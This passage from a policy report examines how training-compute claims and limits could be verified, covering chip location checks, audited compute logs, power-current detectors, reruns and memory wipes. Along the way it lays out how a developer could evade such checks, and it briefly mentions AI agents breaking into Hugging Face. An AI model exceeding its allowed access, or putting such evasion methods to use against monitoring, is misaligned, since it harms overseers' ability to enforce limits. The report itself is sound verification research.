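The new threshold is low enough that a customer would struggle to keep a large training run below it at one site. Renting several smaller clusters might not help, because the rule adds together data centres that are networked to work as a unified whole, and a customer would probably have to link them this way to train one model.

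The rule limits access to computing but doesn't require anyone to report how many FLOP a customer used. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop displays, so a data centre relying on the exemption has to know something about what its customer is running. The rule doesn't cover an American developer renting chips in the United States, so it gives California and the EU almost no help in checking that developer's claim.

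BIS also formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that the government had never enforced. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control remote access to chips directly instead of through their sale.

### Checking where the chips are

All these rules depend on chips staying where their owners say they are. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the US, which are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia says the aim is to combat smuggling and diversion (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are at authorised locations (EconoTimes,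 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*).

The delay limits how far away the chip can be, because nothing travels faster than light. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a trusted server sends a message to a chip and receives the reply a millisecond later, the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. Slow equipment or a roundabout cable can make the chip seem farther away, but not closer. Replies to several servers narrow down the chip's location.

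Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says this method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to show that a chip sold to Singapore is not in Shanghai, but not to reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. Knowing a chip's location also doesn't show who is using it remotely.

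The timing is also useful evidence only if the reply comes from the right chip, so each chip signs its replies with a private key stored inside it. Scher and Thiergart point out that someone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location, for instance by having another machine answer from the permitted country. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia supports attestation, in which a chip sends a signed statement about itself and its software, only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so the older H100s in the example would not support it.

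Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as one cluster at the 2023 order's threshold. It has not said when neoclouds must comply or what happens to those that refuse. Customers can use the results in BIS audits, but Nvidia has not said whether BIS will get the data at other times. Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced chips.

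Inspectors could do this job without special chip features. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Governments could start doing this immediately if they gave one another access. Like Shavit, Scher and Thiergart would follow chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. Inspections and remote checks would both help keep a chip-owner directory accurate, and a Verifier could use the directory to see whose records to request.

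### Audited records of compute use

The developer holds the most detailed records. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their computing between research, safety work and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants companies to slow AI development. Auditors would have to confirm that the company uses the computing they can see as it declared, and that it has no computing hidden from them.

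A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) set out how this might work. The company first logs every job on its chips. Each entry records the chip-hours, the chip type, the time and who started the job. Entries for research jobs also include the code and datasets, while entries for jobs that run a finished model include the model and number of tokens. The log also marks whether a model's output feeds into later training, which matters if the law counts synthetic data.

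The company then converts the hours of different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents, and classifies the jobs, partly with AI and partly by hand. The classification mainly separates work that makes models more capable from work that doesn't, a boundary that Dean and Larsen admit is hard to define. They also want an estimate of idle time, including spare machines and new racks not yet in use, because otherwise a company could pass off secret training as idle capacity.

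In the third step, the company would publish the result, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects chosen at random from those it had classified as not advancing capabilities, so that outsiders could judge the labels. Finally, a third-party auditor would verify the disclosure. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety framework that SB 53 requires companies to publish, and later move them into financial reports or regulations with stronger penalties.

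Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version could verify a real slowdown, because companies would then have a strong incentive to cheat. A company might use outside computing that never enters its log, or label capability research as something else. Staff under pressure to meet a target can also bias their classifications without anyone deciding to lie. Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even under such pressure. The estimate is for a system that nobody has run, and in the blog version of the proposal they say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

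An error of 6% would be tolerable for a rule limiting capability research to, say, a fifth of a company's computing, but it is far too large for a compute threshold. If a developer with a million H100s could misreport 6% of their use, it could hide the equivalent of 60,000 chips. At 40% of peak performance, those could perform 10^26 FLOP in 48 days.

Anthropic has published some figures of this kind. It estimated that between 13 and 20 July 2026, safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development computing and research carried out by AI itself took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The safety figure is close to one in Dean and Larsen's illustrative disclosure, where research that does not advance capabilities takes 4% of all computing and capability research takes 64%, which puts the former at about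 6% of the research total. But Anthropic's figures cover a single week, are the company's own estimates, and omit the total computing used for research.

Even a perfect disclosure of how a company divides its compute would not give the FLOP count of one run. Dean and Larsen count both training and experiments as capability research. If a company with a million H100s spends 64% of the chips' time on capability research at 40% of peak, it performs about 3×10^26 FLOP in two weeks. The published percentages would be the same whether that compute went into one enormous run or thousands of small experiments.

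The log behind the percentages would be much more useful for checking claims about training compute. An auditor could pick out the jobs that contributed to one model, add up their chip-hours and multiply the total by the chips' measured speed. This would give a count based on hardware use, which outsiders currently can't make, though the auditor would still have to look for computing missing from the log.

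How much the public would learn from an audit depends on the terms of access. The nonprofit evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company let METR see a great deal of internal evidence, then redacted most of what had informed METR's conclusions. METR could still publish its main findings and say which of them depended on redacted material. An auditor of training compute could work under similar terms, as long as the developer had no right to redact the FLOP total.

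## Whether the checks work and whether they are needed

### The arithmetic of compute accounting

The Verifier uses compute accounting to look for computation missing from a developer's log. The Verifier checks a sample of the declared jobs, then subtracts the computation that all the declared jobs needed from the total the chips could have done. If the remainder is too small for a forbidden run, the claim that none took place holds.

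For one million H100s over 90 days, the total is:

10^6 chips × 10^15 FLOP/s × 7.78×10^6 seconds ≈ 7.8×10^27 FLOP

A hidden run of 10^26 FLOP would take up only 1.3% of this, so the Verifier has to account for nearly all the rest. (At 40% of peak the run would occupy 3.2% of the chip time, but a cautious Verifier can't count on the Prover being inefficient.) Smaller stocks of chips leave more room for error:

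| H100s | Share that can stay unexplained for 90 days, limit of 10^26 FLOP | Same, limit of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 64% | 6.4% |
| 100,000 | 13% | 1.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.3% | 0.13% |

The 6% error that Dean and Larsen hope auditors could achieve would be enough to enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP on a developer with up to about 214,000 H100s, or a limit of 10^25 FLOP on one with up to about 21,000. A developer with more chips could hide a forbidden run within the error. A Prover can also spread a hidden run over several quarters, and 10^26 FLOP is only 0.3% of what a million H100s can do in a year.

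The subtraction is also hard. Jobs that run at 40% of peak leave 60% of the chips' capacity unused, which in theory is enough for 46 hidden runs. The Verifier therefore has to count a chip as occupied while it waits for data, and to do that safely it must know how fast each job could have run. If the Prover declares 40% of peak when its jobs reach 42%, the difference over 90 days is 1.6×10^26 FLOP. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at RAND, lists this kind of estimate among the problems that still need research.

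### Reading a chip's work from its power supply

A chip draws electricity in different patterns when it is training a model than when it is serving customers, so a sensor outside the chip might tell the two apart without access to any code. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this with a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that goes around a cable and senses the current inside. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current while a chip was idle, training, or doing inference (running a finished model), then fitted a detector to only the idle and inference recordings. The detector flagged whatever didn't resemble this permitted work.

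The detector flagged at least 99.9% of time windows containing training, including training disguised in five different ways. When run as a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

These are very good results, but they come from a single H200 chip hosted by Amodo Design, an engineering company that builds prototypes for verification. At the same rate, a cluster of 20,000 chips would produce about 2,300 false alarms an hour. That estimate is based on one alarm, which is far too few to establish a rate. A Verifier might safely ignore alarms that don't appear on many chips at once, since a large run needs thousands, but a test on one chip can't show how well that would work. Kimpson also didn't test the detector against an opponent who had studied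 it and adapted to it.

The method also depends heavily on the reference recording. If the recording is incomplete, the fault is obvious. When idle time was left out, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. But if the operator secretly trains during the recording, the detector learns to accept training and may then miss it. Scher and Thiergart had predicted that classifying work by power use would probably be difficult against a determined state, but might be feasible if the Verifier had temporary access to the code and so knew which examples were genuine. A sensor could extend one careful check over several months, but could not replace it.

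Kimpson's monitor treats all training as forbidden and gives no FLOP total, so it suits a ban on training better than a compute limit. It could still help with the accounting. If 500,000 of one million chips serve customers and sensors confirm that they do nothing else, the Verifier only has to account for the other 500,000, and the tolerable error rises from 1.3% to 2.6%. Reinforcement learning complicates this because generating the attempts a model learns from is inference. In the earlier example, this inference uses a quarter of the stage's compute, and the monitor would not flag it.

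*Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) notes growing interest in checking only that chips run permitted models, and warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into this approach. Enforcing a FLOP limit is arguably harder, but it would let some training continue.

### Reruns, network limits and memory wipes

Recomputation is better at testing whether declared work is genuine, and a Verifier can use it on a sample of a model's answers as well as on its training. Small numerical differences make both hard to repeat exactly. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers in May, describes a prototype by Roy Rinberg of Harvard that deals with this variation. Software that makes results repeatable seems to slow computation only slightly. The AI company Thinking Machines puts the slowdown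 at 5%, and DeepSeek calls its own minimal.

The reruns need not take much computing either. If the Verifier's machines have 1% of the data centre's capacity and work at a tenth of its efficiency, they can repeat one job in a thousand. A Prover who falsifies 1,000 jobs then has a 63% chance of being caught, and one who falsifies 2,300 has a 90% chance. If each job is a single answer to a customer, 2,300 jobs is very little hidden work. But reruns test only the work that the Prover declares, and they require a machine that both sides trust.

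*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a way to reduce that need for trust. Devices on the network cables record the traffic, and the Prover commits to the records but keeps them. The Verifier later picks some at random, and the Prover must feed them into a secure environment that releases only an agreed summary. Redundant reruns guard against a compromised device, so the two sides need to jointly trust only simple analog parts they can inspect.

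A cruder option is to make large training runs impractical by limiting how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. Machines training one model together constantly exchange corrections to its weights, whereas a machine serving customers mostly sends text. Scher and Thiergart find this option especially promising because it needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code. They imagine groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Ordinary training sends a full set of corrections every few seconds. For a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per correction, sending one set would take 28 hours with a limit of 10 megabytes a second.

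However, developers are learning to train with much less communication. A rough extrapolation from a published 72-billion-parameter model suggests that these methods might cut the slowdown to about a factor of ten, though nobody knows how well they work across thousands of machines.

Regular memory wipes would make this harder, because a group of chips could not build up a partly trained model over several days. The Verifier fills the memory with random data and then asks for it back. If the chips return all of it, they had no room to keep anything else. In Amodo Design's first test, wiping one rack of chips took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped, enough to hold several copies of everything needed to resume training a very large model. Moving the storage drives out of the rack might reduce the time to about 43 minutes. Two such wipes a day would take up 6% of the rack's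 working time.

Zero-knowledge proofs are slow for inference as well as for training. In an informal test on tiny models in 2026, proving that a particular model had produced a token took more than a million times as long as producing it. Here too, proving only a random sample reduces the work. A data centre that used 0.1% of its computing for proofs could cover one token in a billion, so a Prover could expect to produce roughly a billion false tokens before being caught. Some specialists think that each proof would also have to cover the text before the token, which could multiply the computing needed by another 10,000, but others doubt that this is necessary.

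The compute needed for proofs of inference is falling quickly, and according to the workshop summary, real-time proofs for leading models are increasingly plausible in the coming years. The summary's directions for future research include evidence about how much compute a training run used.

### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues divide verification into six layers, each of which could in principle expose a violation on its own. One uses security features built into the chips, two use outside devices (network taps and analog sensors), and three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies). They found a plausible solution to every technical obstacle they identified, but concluded in July 2025 that a determined state could probably get past the chip and device layers until much more research was done. They described whistleblower programmes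 as ready to use.

Scher and Thiergart similarly concluded that the vast majority of methods, though not physical inspection, needed years of research. Kimpson's experiment and Amodo Design's prototypes are early examples of the work both papers called for, but they don't yet change either paper's conclusion. The May 2026 workshop summary also reports that many approaches are not ready for use at scale.

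In confidential computing, a chip runs work in an encrypted environment and attests to the software it has loaded. Current versions are typically impractical for the largest models and offer limited protection against someone with physical access. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would let the data centres reopen.

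### When a declaration is enough

Most of this research assumes a hostile state, which California's Attorney General will rarely have to deal with. A company that concealed a run to avoid SB 53's duties would save itself some paperwork but risk a scandal, so it has little reason to lie. The fine alone is a weak deterrent, because the maximum of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company with the heavier duties. The case for relying on declarations therefore depends mainly on how little a company would gain from a false one and how likely it is to be discovered.

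Large training runs involve many people, and an engineer can easily understand how many chips a run used and for how many days. If 50 employees know that a declared total is false, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 92%. If the state punishes informers and each person's chance is only 0.1%, the chance of at least one report falls to 5%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real employees don't decide independently. But they show why Baker and colleagues say the value of whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

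Assessors inside a company can also compare a declaration with internal records and question the staff who ran the job, which suits a positive claim about one model. However, the company may limit what they can publish. METR reports that Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." A company might give the same reason for redacting a FLOP total, although the assessor could perhaps still confirm whether the total was above or below a threshold.

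Checks become more necessary once the law or an agreement limits training itself. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. In Kaplan's description, each laboratory would commit not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A company that kept to such a limit could fall behind a rival that didn't, so every participant would have equally strong reasons to cheat and to demand proof from the others. Assessors and audited logs might be enough among companies in one country, where courts can compel testimony and order searches.

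Employee testimony, whistleblowers and inspections would not be enough between rival governments, because a state can order its employees to lie, silence whistleblowers and decide which buildings inspectors may enter. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that states' ability to reach an agreement may depend on whether they can verify it. They would need to verify that no large training run took place anywhere in a country, which no single company's declaration can show.

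Baker and colleagues warn that strong checks could expose secrets, hold back innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs them. These risks may be acceptable for a treaty between hostile powers, but they are hard to justify for a law that requires companies to publish a few documents.

### Whether FLOP is the right thing to count

A Verifier could determine a model's total training compute exactly and still learn little about how dangerous the model is. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), call training compute an imperfect proxy for risk. Some models trained with a lot of compute pose little danger, while others that used little could do serious harm, and better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* adds that the proxy worked best when pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training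 compute. Developers now rely much more on other methods, such as distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of another, usually larger model. If the total leaves out the larger model's training compute, a capable model can appear to have used little compute.

Anthropic has pressed the objection furthest since disclosing that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to IT之家, McCandlish argues that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone misses strong models. He cites a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and says it fell outside the rules because they relied on this threshold. He also expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. He wants rules based partly on what a model can do and how fast AI is accelerating research,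 but he would keep a compute threshold for large developers and lower it to 10^25 FLOP.

That would catch more models but make verification ten times harder. On a working cluster, none of the methods described here has come close to the 0.13% accuracy needed for a developer with a million H100s.

The lower threshold has also met political opposition. David Sacks says a bill drafted by Anthropic with a limit of 10^25 would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A run of that size takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40% of peak, or roughly $14 million if an H100 rents for $2 an hour, which a well-funded startup can afford. Restricting the rule to large developers, as Anthropic proposes, answers much of this complaint, as long as the definition of "large" keeps pace with the industry.

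Defenders of thresholds reply that the alternatives would burden small developers more. In 2024, Governor Newsom questioned whether regulation should depend on the number of computations or on a system's actual risks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* answered that thresholds were the best available tool for reducing the burden of regulation. Assessing a model's actual risks requires testing it, and without a threshold that could mean testing every small model too. If regulators use the FLOP count only to choose which models to examine more closely, it can serve that purpose even if it predicts danger poorly.

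This defence works for a law that uses the compute count to trigger evaluations, but it is weaker for a treaty that relies on the count to keep dangerous models from being built. Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for an international slowdown, would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that monitors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. After Anthropic's disclosure, backslashN asked whether clusters too small for anyone to monitor could already train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3×10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP.

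The project optimistically estimates that a treaty could leave as little as 0.1% of the world's AI computing unmonitored. If the world had ten million H100s, that would be 10,000 chips, which at 40% of peak would need about 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. Another threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency would cut the time to 96 days. By the argument in Nesov's reply, a treaty would therefore remain effective for some time, but how long depends on how fast algorithms improve, which chip monitoring cannot control.

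Pretraining loss, the measure Pachocki favours, tracks what a model can do more closely than training compute does, but it does not reflect reinforcement learning, and Kaplan thinks a complete system would have to make up for its drawbacks. The work on verification would still be useful if the measure changed. Baker and colleagues point out that, whatever the rule, much of the task is to identify which models, data and code the chips actually ran, so that the Verifier can test them. To enforce a limit on loss or on dangerous abilities, a Verifier would still need to know that the developer had handed over its strongest model, and to look for chip time that the developer had not explained.
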